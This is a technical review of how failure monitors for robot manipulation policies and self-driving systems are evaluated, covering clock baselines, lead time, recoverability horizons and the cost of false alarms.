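The rule for raising an alarm matters as much as the unit. When any crossing of 50% risk counted as an alarm, Zhu and colleagues' VLA-Scope caught 83.5% of failures by step 60, with false alarms in 50.7% of successful runs. When only the risk at step 60 counted, it caught 70.7% of failures with false alarms in 12.5% of successful runs, and balanced accuracy rose from 66% to 79%.

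The second pair of figures, which looks better, describes a monitor that checks the risk only once, at step 60, and raises no alarm before then. Of the 381 successful runs that reached 50% risk, about 287 had fallen back below 50% by that step.

Most of these false alarms came at step 10, the first step that VLA-Scope scores, when the risk was already at or above 50% in 36.1% of the successful runs (about 271). Starting the alarm later, or requiring the risk to stay high for several steps, would probably remove many false alarms but would delay some true ones, because about 60% of the failed runs were also above the threshold at step 10.

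Zhu and colleagues also score every run at fixed fractions of its length. AUROC rises from 0.83 a quarter of the way through to 0.98 at the last scored step. A monitor can't use these checkpoints during a run, because the run's length isn't known until it ends. A quarter of the way through, a failed run is at step 55 and a 100-step success is at step 25, so elapsed time may account for part of the difference.

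### The OpenVLA occlusion study

Mahato and Ren report a monitor that had an excellent AUROC but also gave frequent warnings. They ran OpenVLA 20 times on each of five LIBERO-10 tasks, with unaltered images and with three kinds of alteration, including the black rectangle that cut success from 57% to 17%. In each failed run, a program logged the first event that matched one of these rules, with distances in simulator units.

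| Event | Rule |
|---|---|
| Wrong object | The gripper closes near an object other than the one in the instruction |
| Drop | A held object falls by more than 0.06 and ends up more than 0.12 from the gripper |
| Stalled progress | The distance to the target shrinks by less than 0.015 over 25 steps |
| Timeout | The run ends in failure without any of the other events |

The monitor should give high scores to the event step and the 15 steps before it. A stalled-progress event comes only after 25 steps with little progress, so the whole 15-step window lies inside the stall, and high scores there aren't really predictions. Nobody checked the logged times against the actual runs.

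The main monitor is a logistic probe on the activity of one OpenVLA layer. Mahato and Ren tested it on steps from failed runs with the black rectangle. At layer 16, the best of the three layers they tried, its AUROC was 0.972. A simpler score, based on the average difference in activity between failed and successful runs, reached 0.654. A third score, based on how much the actions varied across several slight changes to the image, reached 0.496, which is about chance.

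The probe's area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) was only 0.352. The two figures are compatible because the target steps are rare. If a failed run has 500 steps, only 16 count as positive. A threshold that catches 80% of those 16 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 484 gives about 13 correct flags and 24 false ones, so only 35% of the flags are correct. Random ranking would get about 3%, so the probe still carries a strong signal on these runs.

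#### Why the warnings were so frequent

Mahato and Ren set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the step scores from runs with unaltered images. A warning starts after two consecutive scores above the threshold and lasts three steps, followed by a five-step pause. At layer 16, there were 3.32 warnings per run, although warnings were active during only 2.63% of the steps, which implies runs of about 380 steps. At 20 steps per second, the rate in Podolinsky and colleagues' LIBERO-X tests, that would be roughly 630 warnings per hour.

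AUROC did not reveal this problem because it was calculated only from failed runs. It measures how well the probe finds the dangerous steps within those runs.

The warning count is weak evidence of the probe's quality because Mahato and Ren counted warnings on the same runs they used to set the threshold. About 5% of the scores in those runs had to exceed it, even if the scores were random. The count therefore depends mainly on the percentile and on how the high scores cluster, and new runs could produce more or fewer warnings.

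Some of the 3.32 warnings may be correct. The study calls a run "clean" if the image is unaltered, even if the run fails, and OpenVLA failed in 43 of the 100 clean runs in the main comparison.

#### Long lead times from poor monitors

In another experiment with the black rectangle, the robot received a dummy command whenever a warning was active. The table lists the monitors in order of AUROC.

| Monitor | Layer | AUROC | Lead time | Warnings per run |
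|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic probe | 16 | 0.815 | 182 steps | 10.0 |
| Logistic probe | 8 | 0.811 | 164 steps | 6.5 |
| Average difference | 16 | 0.612 | 375 steps | 6.5 |
| Average difference | 8 | 0.604 | 405 steps | 7.0 |
| Average difference | 10 | 0.572 | 430 steps | – |
| Logistic probe | 10 | 0.557 | 335 steps | 3.3 |

The four monitors that are worst at ranking steps have the longest lead times. A monitor that raises several warnings in every run will usually raise the first one early, whether or not anything is wrong. Even the two better probes gave their first warning more than 160 steps before the event, although they had learned to recognise only the last 20 steps. These lead times are therefore poor evidence that the monitors can predict failure.

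#### Shared starting states

The probe's training and test runs used the same tasks, starting states and random seed. The black rectangle also appeared in the same places, because the seed, task, run number and step determined its position. A test run could therefore nearly repeat a training run, and the probe could score well by memorising its training data.

Two results suggest that this matters. When the researchers shifted the image instead of covering part of it, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.972 to 0.689 and its AUPRC to 0.062. These runs shared the starting states, but the different images led the robot along different paths. The dummy commands also changed the path, and with them the layer-16 AUROC was 0.815. Neither result isolates memorisation, since a new kind of shift or an interrupted robot may be harder to judge for other reasons. (The researchers also trained the probe on a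 20-step window and tested it on a 15-step one, which is a smaller problem.)

The 0.689 is the better guide to performance on a new shift, but it may still overstate that performance because of the shared starting states. A stronger test would use new starting states and seeds, set the threshold on separate successful runs, and report false alarms and lead time at that threshold.

### Seconds before a crash

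Researchers working on self-driving cars faced the same measurement problems earlier, and they usually report lead time in seconds. *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2018) predicted the failures of a learned driving model two seconds ahead. It measured the share of failures avoided for a given share of time with a person driving, so it counted the burden of alarms as human driving time rather than as a number of interruptions.

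*Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (2018) found that the model's uncertainty peaked between 1.2 and 5.2 seconds before simulated crashes. A peak can be recognised only after it has passed, so these times overstate the available warning. With a threshold chosen to give three seconds' warning, the detection rate was 73%.

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Calzana and colleagues, 2019) includes the required reaction time in its scoring. Its monitor, SelfOracle, learns to reconstruct camera images from drives in good weather and raises an alarm when the reconstruction error is high. An alarm counts as a correct prediction only if it falls in a window of about three seconds that ends more than four seconds before a crash or road departure. The researchers ignore the five seconds or so after each crash, while the car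 returns to the road, and count repeated false alarms only once.

SelfOracle predicted 77% of crashes and road departures up to six seconds ahead, with a false-alarm rate of 1% in familiar conditions. That is 1% of three-second windows, or about 12 false alarms per hour. The rate was higher in changed weather and light. For one version of the monitor with one driving model, it rose from 4.2% of windows to 13.4%, and only a third of the alarms in changed conditions were true.

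A later comparison, *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), checked for alarms one, two and three seconds before each failure. It treats three seconds as enough warning to avoid a failure at the simulated car's speed of 30 miles per hour. The table compares SelfOracle with a monitor that measures disagreement among ten copies of the driving model, each trained from a different random start.

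| Cause of failure | Monitor | 1 s before | 2 s before | 3 s before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather or darkness | Ten models | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Extreme weather or darkness | SelfOracle | 100% | 96% | 89% |
| Moderate weather | Ten models | 100% | 98% | 79% |
| Moderate weather | SelfOracle | 98% | 91% | 62% |
| Faulty driving model, good weather | Ten models | 100% | 97% | 87% |
| Faulty driving model, good weather | SelfOracle | 82% | 49% | 41% |

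Most of these differences appear only when the monitor must warn two or three seconds before a failure, so a single detection rate would hide them. SelfOracle does worst when the weather is familiar and the driving model causes the failure, which is expected because its score measures only how unusual the image is.

The median lead time can look reassuring even if a monitor misses nearly everything, when it is calculated only from the events the monitor catches. *BATON* (2026) is about predicting handovers between a driver and a car's automation. In one of its tasks, at one false alarm per hour, the better of two models caught 7.3% of the handovers and gave at least two seconds' notice for 4.1%. The median lead time for the handovers it caught was two seconds.

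*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counts consecutive flagged frames as one alarm. A plan is dangerous if it would bring the car within a metre of another road user, and an alarm is false if no dangerous plan occurs during it or in the next three seconds. The best monitor caught 34% to 54% of dangerous episodes, depending on the driving system, with one false alarm every two minutes, and 71% to 84% with one every 30 seconds. These are not early detection rates, because an episode also counted as caught if the alarm came during it.

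Their test contained only 50 minutes of driving, too little to measure a rate of one false alarm per hour. If false alarms occur independently, even a monitor that raised none in that time could have a true rate of up to 3.6 per hour, at 95% confidence. Robot studies have the same limitation. Zhu and colleagues' 751 successful runs total only about 70 minutes at 20 steps per second.

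## Checking whether a monitor detects failure or only elapsed time

Some monitors score well largely because successful runs end early, as they do on LIBERO, while failed runs usually continue to the time limit. Late in a test, nearly every run still going will fail, so almost any alarm is correct. A clock baseline, which reads no sensors and raises an alarm after a fixed number of steps, shows how well a monitor can score using elapsed time alone.

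### How run length gets into a score

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* uses the usual scoring rule, which counts an alarm raised at any step in a run. An alarm at step 150 can therefore be correct in a failed run that lasts 220 steps, while a successful run that ends at step 100 is over before that alarm could count as false.

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) measured how strong this effect can be in runs of OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 on LIBERO. All 262 failures in the data ended at the 220-step limit. As a control, the paper used the number of action chunks in each run as the failure score. This counter had an AUROC of 1.000 in all 18 validation splits and in three further tests on held-out tasks.

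More sophisticated scores can also depend on elapsed time. STAC and SAFE-MLP add up values over the run, so both tend to rise as it goes on. Even random noise can appear to detect failure if failed runs last longer and researchers rank runs by their highest score. Suppose successful runs last 100 steps, failed runs last 220, and the score at each step is an independent random number. For one failed and one successful run, the highest of the 320 scores is equally likely to come at any step, so it comes from the failed run with probability 220/320. The AUROC is therefore 0.69.

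One of the monitors in *RESCUE* counts the chunks since the gripper last moved more than a centimetre between plans. Its AUROC was 0.979 over whole runs, but fell to 0.637 when Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues limited all runs of a task to the same early window. Run length probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because the early window also leaves out later steps in which a stuck robot really does stop moving.

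Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, found the same problem in their own evaluation. On one LIBERO suite, successful OpenVLA-OFT runs took a median of 13 planning steps and failed runs took 28. The table gives AUROC for four scores, first over whole runs and then over the first five planning steps, which every run reached.

| What the score measures | Whole run | First five planning steps |
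|---|---|---|
| Change in the plan when the instruction is reworded | 0.836 | 0.480 |
| Change in the plan when the image is slightly cropped or recoloured | 0.959 | 0.444 |
| Change in the plan when noise is added to internal activity | 1.000 | 0.539 |
| Disagreement between successive plans | 1.000 | 0.629 |

All four intervals in the last column include chance. But only 14 of the 500 runs failed, so the test could easily have missed a moderate early signal. The whole-run AUROCs are also higher than the 0.68 or so (28/41) that pure noise would produce from extra length alone. Either the scores drift upwards with time or a failing robot behaves differently later in the run, and a whole-run AUROC can't distinguish these explanations.

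### The best accuracy a clock can reach

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *EgoOddball*, derived a limit on what run length alone can achieve. Let F_S(τ) be the share of successful runs that have ended by step τ, and F_F(τ) the same share for failed runs. A clock that raises its alarm after τ steps flags exactly the runs that last longer than τ. Its detection rate is therefore 1 − F_F(τ), and the share of successful runs without an alarm is F_S(τ). Balanced accuracy is the average of the two:

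½ × [1 + F_S(τ) − F_F(τ)]

The best clock uses the step where the gap between F_S and F_F is largest. If that gap is D⁺, the ceiling is ½ × (1 + D⁺).

Suppose 90% of successful runs end by step 40 and all failed runs continue to step 60. A clock that raises an alarm just after step 40 catches every failure and flags 10% of the successes, so its balanced accuracy is 0.95. A clock with a later alarm can score higher if some of the remaining successes finish before step 60. If successes and failures have the same distribution of lengths, D⁺ is zero and no clock can do better than 0.50.

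The calculation needs only the length and outcome of each run, so a team can do it before choosing a monitor. Li, Fan and colleagues applied it to 25 sets of runs released with FIPER, Sentinel and SAFE. The ceiling was at least 0.76 in 21 of them. In the other four, many successful runs also continued to the limit. For example, every run on one real robot lasted 50 steps, which gives a ceiling of 0.50. Some of the 25 sets may contain the same runs, so they can't be treated as independent.

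Failures can create the problem without reaching a time limit. In FIPER's stacking task, hardly any failures reached the limit, but failures lasted so much longer than successes that the ceiling was 0.99. Improving a policy doesn't necessarily help. If successful runs become shorter and failed runs stay the same length, the gap between the two distributions of run length can't shrink.

A high ceiling does not show that a monitor uses elapsed time. It shows how much of the monitor's accuracy elapsed time could explain.

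### The clock against FIPER

The ceiling is too generous for a direct comparison because it uses the test runs to pick the best alarm step. Li, Fan and colleagues therefore also tested a clock, which replaces FIPER's scores with the number of elapsed steps, under FIPER's procedure. The clock used the same calibration runs, windows, threshold types and rules for choosing settings. They first ran FIPER's released code and came within 0.05 of its published results on all five tasks.

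| Task | Ceiling for balanced accuracy | Clock: balanced accuracy | FIPER: balanced accuracy | Clock: time-weighted accuracy | FIPER: time-weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 0.759 | 0.726 | 0.661 | 0.511 | 0.542 |
| Stacking | 0.992 | 0.500 | 0.732 | 0.500 | 0.617 |
| PushT (T-shaped block) | 0.995 | 0.971 | 0.712 | 0.525 | 0.554 |
| Pretzel | 0.900 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.498 | 0.676 |
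| PushChair | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.969 | 0.833 | 0.836 |

The clock matches or beats FIPER's balanced accuracy on four of the five tasks, and its average is slightly higher (0.81 against 0.78). On PushT, where every failed run lasts to the 38-step limit, the clock's balanced accuracy is 0.259 higher. The last two tasks have only 20 test runs each.

FIPER raises most of its alarms on PushT early, so these results don't mean that it only responds to elapsed time. Many of the alarms are false, though. Both monitors catch nearly all the failures there, and the clock does better almost entirely because it raises fewer false alarms. It flags 6% of successful runs, while FIPER flags 56%. In a separate check at one threshold setting, only 21% of FIPER's detections on PushT came after the point by which 95% of successful calibration runs had ended.

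The stacking result shows why it helps to calculate the ceiling as well. The calibrated clock never raises an alarm in stacking, because its threshold comes from the lengths of successful calibration runs and is too high for the test runs. It scores 0.50, even though a better-chosen alarm step would separate successes from failures almost perfectly by run length alone.

FIPER does better on time-weighted accuracy, which gives less credit for late alarms. The clock is clearly worse than FIPER on Stacking and Pretzel, and not significantly better on any task. However, this measure only partly prevents a monitor from scoring well by tracking elapsed time alone. The best possible clock would score 0.646 on Stacking and 0.570 on PushT, slightly above FIPER's 0.617 and 0.554.

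### Sentinel's released runs

Sentinel's temporal score, STAC, raises an alarm when its running sum exceeds the 95th percentile of the final sums in successful calibration runs. Under the same rule, a monitor that tracks only elapsed time raises an alarm once a run has lasted longer than about 95% of those successful runs.

In the real chair-pushing task, successful runs lasted 12 to 24 steps and failed runs lasted 40 to 84. Predicting failure from elapsed time alone gave a balanced accuracy of 0.90, compared with 0.75 to 0.85 for different versions of STAC and 0.95 for GPT-4o. With only ten successes and ten failures, the difference between GPT-4o and elapsed time could easily be chance. In ten sets of simulated PushT runs, elapsed time scored between 0.89 and 1.00 and STAC between 0.57 and 1.00. The released data do not include the box-closing task, on which STAC had its best published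 results.

A fair comparison must also let the clock and the monitor raise alarms at the same times. In the chair task, the clock's time-weighted accuracy was 0.757 and GPT-4o's was 0.745. But the clock could raise an alarm every four steps, while GPT-4o judged each run only twice. When Li, Fan and colleagues limited the clock to GPT-4o's query times, the clock's score fell to 0.643. Neither difference was statistically significant.

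### Changing only the stopping rule

To isolate the effect of the stopping rule, the same team collected 816 new runs of the GR00T policy on four tasks in the SimplerEnv simulator. Every run continued to a fixed length, even if the robot succeeded earlier. The team then scored the same runs again as if each had stopped at its first success.

The clock's balanced accuracy rose from 0.500 under the first stopping rule to 0.965 under the second, where it flagged every failure and 7% of the successes. The robot behaved identically under both rules, so the whole gain comes from the change in stopping rule.

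The researchers specified this test in advance, but they point out that its design nearly determined the result. Every failed run lasts for the full time allowed, and the clock's threshold is set from the lengths of successful runs. The result could have been different only if successful runs had also lasted nearly that long.

### Comparing runs that are still active

A fixed-step comparison removes this advantage. Researchers choose a step, such as a quarter of the maximum run length, and keep only the runs of a task that are still active at that step. They then check whether alarms or scores up to that step separate the runs that will fail from those that will succeed. The clock's output is the same for all these runs, so its balanced accuracy and AUROC are both 0.50.

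At a quarter of the maximum length, FIPER's balanced accuracy was 0.547 on Sorting, 0.601 on Stacking, 0.533 on PushT and 0.669 on Pretzel. Only the Sorting and Stacking results were clearly above chance. In the chair task, too few successful runs were still active at that point to calculate a figure. FIPER therefore gives some early information, but much less than you would expect from its whole-run scores.

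VLA-Scope's AUROC at step 60 already meets this condition, since no run had ended by then. Run length can't explain that figure, but differences between tasks and kinds of shift could.

Repeating the comparison at several steps shows when each score becomes useful. Li, Tan and colleagues did this with 500 runs with an extra mug in the scene, of which 51 failed. For the first seven planning steps, only the score based on rewording the instruction was better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.60 to 0.62. By the twelfth step, disagreement between successive plans and sensitivity to added noise had higher AUROCs, between 0.70 and 0.79. The rewording score would make a poor early alarm on its own, because over the first five planning steps, a threshold low enough to catch 80% of the failures would also flag 68% of the successes.

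Later comparisons include only the successful runs that are still in progress, because many have already finished. Those that remain are unusually slow, and in some of them the robot may have recovered from a mistake. A monitor could look worse late in the run only because these successes are harder to distinguish from failures.

The step at which monitors are compared can also change which one looks best. On FIPER's Sorting task, Li, Fan and colleagues ranked five monitors and the clock by balanced accuracy, first over whole runs and then at the quarter mark. The order reversed in 14 of the 15 pairs. On Stacking, the two rankings broadly agreed. Without the clock, the evidence for a reversal on Sorting was inconclusive. The whole-run ranking is unreliable, but the quarter-mark ranking doesn't establish that a different monitor is best.

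### What SAFE's truncation leaves uncorrected

*SAFE* corrects for differences in run length within each LIBERO task by truncating every run to the length of the task's shortest run. In one released set of π0-FAST runs, truncation lowered the AUROC of a simple score based on the policy's least likely action token from 0.88 to 0.63.

Differences between tasks remain if researchers pool all the runs. Suppose task A's shortest run takes 30 steps, task B's takes 60, and task B fails more often. A clock truncated at each task's shortest run then gives every run of task B a higher score, so it ranks failures above successes more often than chance would. In the π0-FAST runs, the truncated clock's pooled AUROC was 0.587, but it fell to 0.45 without one task in which all 50 runs failed.

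A program given only each task's failure rate reached a pooled AUROC of 0.843 on the same runs. Those rates came from other labelled runs of the same tasks, so a monitor tested on new tasks couldn't do this directly. This still shows how much a pooled AUROC can depend on the mix of tasks. Calculating AUROC within each task and averaging the results removes this effect. Using equal numbers of successes and failures for each task, as *SAFE* does on its real robot, also stops differences between tasks from raising a clock's score.

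Truncation also discards most of the run. On four of FIPER's five tasks, the shortest run covers 16% to 24% of the maximum length. The score can't reflect how well a monitor detects failures that begin after that point. FIPER's balanced accuracy on Sorting was 0.538 within the shortest run's length, compared with 0.634 among runs still active halfway through.

Fixed-step comparisons let researchers examine later failures, but they don't always lead to a better choice of monitor. Li, Fan and colleagues used half of the sorting runs to choose a monitor and the other half to test it. Truncation and the quarter-mark comparison led them to the same choice.

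### A procedure for testing a monitor

*EgoOddball* combines these checks into five steps:

1. **State the stopping rules.** Report when successful and failed runs end, the time limit for each task, and how many runs of each outcome reach it.
2. **Calculate the ceiling.** Use the run lengths to find the highest balanced accuracy a clock could reach.
3. **Calibrate a clock in the same way as the monitor.** Give both the same calibration runs, settings and opportunities to raise an alarm.
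4. **Compare runs still active at several fixed steps.** Do this within each task and report how many successes and failures remain. *EgoOddball* gives no result with fewer than five of either.
5. **Choose settings on separate runs.** Don't choose a window or threshold type on the runs used for the final result.

The last step guards against a different source of error, which affects FIPER's published results. When Li, Fan and colleagues chose settings on half of the test runs and evaluated them on the other half, FIPER's time-weighted accuracy fell by 0.040 on average and by 0.153 on Pretzel. Its balanced accuracy hardly changed.

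### How much vision adds

Even a monitor that predicts failure better than elapsed time alone may not need camera images. The arm's position and recent movements can show that the robot has stalled or is moving erratically, and they take less computation to process than images. Li, Fan and colleagues therefore tested whether an image-based score improves a monitor that already has the task, the elapsed time and the history of the robot's state and actions.

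The researchers trained the monitor with and without the image score on earlier runs, then tested both versions unchanged on 1,248 new GR00T runs of 60 steps each. The runs covered two simulated tasks, one with a carrot and one with a spoon. Among runs that had not yet succeeded a quarter of the way through, adding the image score raised the average AUROC from 0.7717 to 0.7752. The gain of 0.0035 has a 95% interval from 0.0007 to 0.0062, well below the 0.02 that the researchers had set in advance as a useful improvement. In 1,000 pairs of a failed and a successful run, a gain of this size means ranking three or four more pairs correctly. The image score helped slightly on the spoon task and hurt slightly on the carrot task.

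This test of vision is narrow because the added score measured only how unfamiliar the current image looked, not whether the robot held the carrot or had moved it towards the right place. The policy also uses the camera to choose its actions, so the action history already carries some visual information. A monitor that measures contact or progress more directly might gain more. An earlier test with 416 runs was inconclusive because one of its four tasks had only four successful runs left at the quarter mark, fewer than the planned minimum of five.

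### Elapsed time as evidence

A monitor can legitimately use elapsed time. An operator knows how long the robot has been working, and a robot still working long after most successful runs would have ended probably needs help. Li, Fan and colleagues accept this, but they object to crediting the camera or the policy's internal activity with accuracy that a clock alone would provide. In *RESCUE*'s cost comparison, a fixed-step rule did better than the monitor that counts steps without progress.

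A clock usually warns too late. Ahmed and colleagues compared their monitor, MIND, with a clock that raises an alarm once a run outlasts 95% of successful ones. The clock's alarms came 49 to 158 steps after the failure began, while MIND's came 10 to 28 steps after. Neither predicted the failure, but the difference is good evidence that MIND responds to more than elapsed time. Using a clock also requires knowing how long a task normally takes, which is a problem for new tasks and for robots that may pause.

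Most of the audit's analyses, apart from the GR00T tests, are exploratory, and the researchers made some choices after seeing results. They did not rerun *SAFE*'s learned monitors, so the findings about *SAFE* concern its data and scoring method rather than the monitors' performance. They also computed most of the intervals with the calibration runs held fixed. When they resampled Sentinel's calibration runs as well as its test runs, the median width of the intervals for STAC's balanced accuracy rose from 0.19 to 0.27.

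The audit also uses each run's final outcome rather than a label for when the failure began. A monitor can therefore outperform elapsed time alone at every fixed step and still raise its alarms only after the mistake that caused the failure.

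## Whether an alarm comes in time to help and what false alarms cost

To be useful, an alarm must come while the planned response can still work. That deadline differs between responses and can fall before or after the failure onset that researchers use to measure lead time. An alarm that comes after a robot's mistake can still help if the robot can undo it, and an earlier alarm may be useless if nobody can react quickly enough.

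| Response | What it needs | What a false alarm costs |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Time to brake before any damage | An interrupted run |
| Reset and new attempt | Nothing from the current run | The work so far, a reset and another attempt |
| Scripted recovery | A state from which the policy can still finish in time | A delay, and possibly a lost grasp |
| Another policy or model | The same, plus time for it to respond | A delay, and possibly a worse plan |
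| Human takeover | The same, plus time for a person to look and take control | Someone's attention |

### PREFAIL: the last moment to brake

*PREFAIL* (Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues, 2026) measured the deadline for an emergency stop. In its test, a robot arm carries an object on a flat tray at maximum speed, and a run fails if the object falls off.

The deadline is the last step at which stopping the arm still keeps the object on the tray. To find it, the researchers replay a failed run and stop the arm halfway between the start and the fall. They then try a later stop if the object stayed on the tray, or an earlier one if it fell, halving the interval each time. They did this in simulation and on a real robot, where someone had to reset the scene after each replay. The search assumes that if a stop works at one moment, any earlier stop would have worked too.

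An alarm after the deadline counts as an error, even if the run fails. On 254 real runs, a monitor that tracks how the object moves relative to the tray had a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.99. Ten versions of FAIL-Detect flagged every run.

On average, the alarms came after 93% of the time to the deadline had passed. Shangguan and colleagues count a late alarm as an advantage, because the robot gets more work done before it has to slow down. But one of their runs failed after 0.86 seconds, and an alarm at 93% of the time to its deadline would leave less than 0.06 seconds, which is too short for a person to react.

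The robot automatically slows down as the predicted risk rises. In one run, it finished successfully in 1.3 seconds, against a planned 1.2. Moving slowly from the start would have taken at least 1.8 seconds. With this response, a false alarm delays the robot by a fraction of a second.

### RESCUE: trying each response from the same moment

Recovering a failed grasp is harder to test than braking, because the outcome depends on what the policy does afterwards. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues use a simulator to try different responses from exactly the same moment:

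1. They run the policy normally and save the complete state of the simulator and the policy every 8 or 10 steps.
2. They restore each saved state of a failed run and let the policy continue from it at least four times, with small random changes to the arm commands. Where the result is close, they use 16 attempts.
3. They repeat this with a scripted recovery. The robot pauses, lowers and opens its gripper if it was closed, backs away, and returns control to the policy.
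4. For each state and response, they estimate the probability of success within the rest of the original 220-step limit.

The recoverability horizon is the last saved state at which at least one allowed response has an estimated success probability of 50% or more. The estimate is deliberately cautious, so a response must succeed in at least 10 of 16 attempts to meet that threshold.

The main tests used OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, each on 481 altered tasks from LIBERO-Plus. OpenVLA-OFT failed 66 times. If the policy just continued, 14 of those failures had a recoverable point, with a median horizon at step 44. When scripted recovery was also allowed, 34 had one, with a median horizon at step 64. For the other 32, neither response was good enough at any saved moment, so even a perfectly timed alarm could only have led to a reset or an untested response.

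Continuing succeeded in those 14 cases because the commands were randomly changed. OpenVLA-OFT doesn't sample its actions, so an exact continuation would have repeated the failure. Without the random changes, continuing never succeeded in the 61 failures that the team could replay exactly, but 31 of them still had a recoverable point with scripted recovery. This is good evidence that the recovery itself made the difference.

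The same script did harm in other tests. For π0.5, 25 of 55 failures had a recoverable point whether the policy continued or switched to scripted recovery, but with the script the median horizon came earlier, at step 70 instead of step 90. The team also weakened OpenVLA-OFT by adding errors to its actions. With moderate errors, 50 of 51 failures were recoverable by continuing and 43 by scripted recovery. With larger errors, 51 of 87 were recoverable by continuing and 41 by scripted recovery. The script may have undone good grasps by opening the gripper.

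The horizon also depends on the time limit. In a preliminary test, resetting π0.5's time limit after each restored state changed the result for 29 of its 55 failures. The chances of recovery also do not always decline steadily. In 8 of 20 failures that the team examined more closely, the success rate of scripted recovery fell and then rose again.

### Alarms after the horizon

Every monitor in the study usually raised its alarm after the last moment at which the policy could have succeeded by continuing. That moment often comes very early, so even an alarm at a random time would have been late in about 73% of OpenVLA-OFT's recoverable failures. On the LIBERO-Plus tasks, the team's version of the *SAFE* monitor was late about as often as random alarms, so its timing there was not clearly better than chance.

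The horizon can also pass before anything looks wrong. In runs where the robot later dropped an object, the horizon came a median of 34 steps before the drop. In the median case, an alarm 20 steps before the drop would have a positive lead time but still come 14 steps too late for the policy to recover by continuing.

### How many false alarms a reset can pay for

A reset is always possible in these tests, so the question is whether stopping a run early saves more than it wastes. It saves the rest of the run if the run was failing, but wastes a reset and another attempt if the run would have succeeded. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues measure both the savings and the waste in resets, and assume that a typical successful run of 97 steps is equivalent to a tenth of a reset. One step is then equivalent to c = 0.1/97, or about 0.00103 resets.

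Their worked example uses the monitor that counts steps since the gripper last moved. OpenVLA-OFT failed in 13.7% of runs, and the monitor detected 87.9% of those failures. In failed runs, the alarm came at step 133 of 220 on average, so detecting a failure saved an average of 87 steps, or about 0.090 resets.

A false alarm costs much more:

- The reset itself costs 1.
- Completing the task from a fresh start costs another 0.297 on average, including any further failures.
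- The stopped run would have continued for about 54 more steps, which saves 0.056.

Each false alarm adds about 1.24 resets in total. In 1,000 runs, the monitor stops about 121 failures early and saves about 10.8 resets. Nine false alarms would cancel that saving, and at its actual false-alarm rate of 7.25%, the monitor raises about 63, which add about 78 resets.

To get the break-even rate f\*, set the savings equal to the losses. Let p be the share of runs that fail, d the detection rate, T the length of a failed run, t the average alarm step in detected failures, and W the cost of a false alarm. Then p × d × c(T − t) = (1 − p) × f\* × W, so

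f\* = [p / (1 − p)] × d × c(T − t) / W

With these inputs, the break-even rate is f\* = 0.159 × 0.879 × 0.090 / 1.24, or about 1.01%. The realised rate was 7.25%, about seven times as high. For π0.5, the break-even rate was 0.45% and the realised rate was 7.04%.

Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would be worth using only if its false-alarm rate were no higher than 2.8 to 3.3% with OpenVLA-OFT and 2.0 to 2.4% with π0.5. The exact limit depends on when the false alarms occur. The common target of 5% is therefore too high for this response, and monitors often exceed even that rate. The *SAFE*-style monitor, with its threshold set for 5%, raised false alarms in 26.5% of successful runs on new tasks, which added about half a reset per completed task.

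Using scripted recovery instead of a reset cut the extra cost of alarms by a factor of 3 to 13, but even then no monitor had a clearly lower cost than never intervening. Choosing thresholds to minimise cost directly resulted in no alarms during the test for five of eight combinations of monitor and response.

Monitors can be worth using when failures are common, because more alarms are true and each new attempt is less likely to succeed anyway. In three of six evaluations on the weakened versions of OpenVLA-OFT, the *SAFE*-style monitor required fewer resets per completed task than never intervening. The largest reduction was 0.043 resets per completed task, in an evaluation where 34% of runs failed. This evidence is weak, because no monitor showed a clear reduction in any of 15 comparisons when the researchers resampled whole tasks instead of runs. Of the 75 verdicts based on the usual detection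 and timing measures, 61 were in favour of the same monitors.

### When failure or a reset costs more or less

All the runs were simulated, every failure was a timeout, and the researchers assumed the relative values of resets and robot time. Their values make a reset equal to about 50 seconds of robot time at 20 steps per second, which is plausible if a person has to walk over and rearrange the objects. They also tried valuing a typical successful run at half a reset, and the step-counting monitor still produced a net loss.

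The formula implies that, with the same alarms, the monitor would at least break even if a reset took less than about 78% of the time of a typical successful run. A robot that can quickly clear its own workspace might reset that fast.

A timeout wastes time but causes no damage. Suppose instead that each failure also causes damage equivalent to D resets, and that stopping prevents the damage in a share s of detected failures. Detecting a failure then saves 0.090 + sD resets on average. A false alarm also loses more, because the new attempt may fail and cause damage. With about 0.159 failures per completed task, the loss per false alarm rises to 1.24 + 0.159D resets. The table gives the resulting break-even false-alarm rates for the step-counting monitor.

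| Damage per failure | Stop prevents all of it | Stop prevents it in 1 of 4 detected failures | Stop prevents it in 1 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 reset | 10.9% | 3.4% | 1.9% |
| 10 resets | 49.8% | 12.8% | 5.4% |
| 100 resets | 81.6% | 20.5% | 8.2% |

If every stop came in time, damage equivalent to only 0.6 resets would justify the monitor's 7.25% false-alarm rate. If one in ten stops came in time, the damage would have to be equivalent to about 32 resets. However severe the damage, the monitor is useful only if the share of failures in which it prevents damage is larger than the share of successes it interrupts.

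Severe failures are therefore a good reason to accept more false alarms, but only if the alarms come before the damage. We can't tell from the timeouts how often alarms would come that early. Replays like those in *PREFAIL* could measure this, at least in simulation.

### Task success with and without alarms

Several teams let the alarm trigger a response and measured how often the robot then completed its task. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (Landeg and Tambe, 2026) gives a formula for the effect on the success rate. If a policy succeeds in a share S of runs and fails in a share F, and the alarms rescue a share r of the failures and disrupt a share b of the successes, the success rate changes by rF − bS. On one LIBERO suite, π0.5 already succeeded in 99.2% of runs, so disrupting 1% of those successes would lower the success rate even if the alarms rescued every failure.

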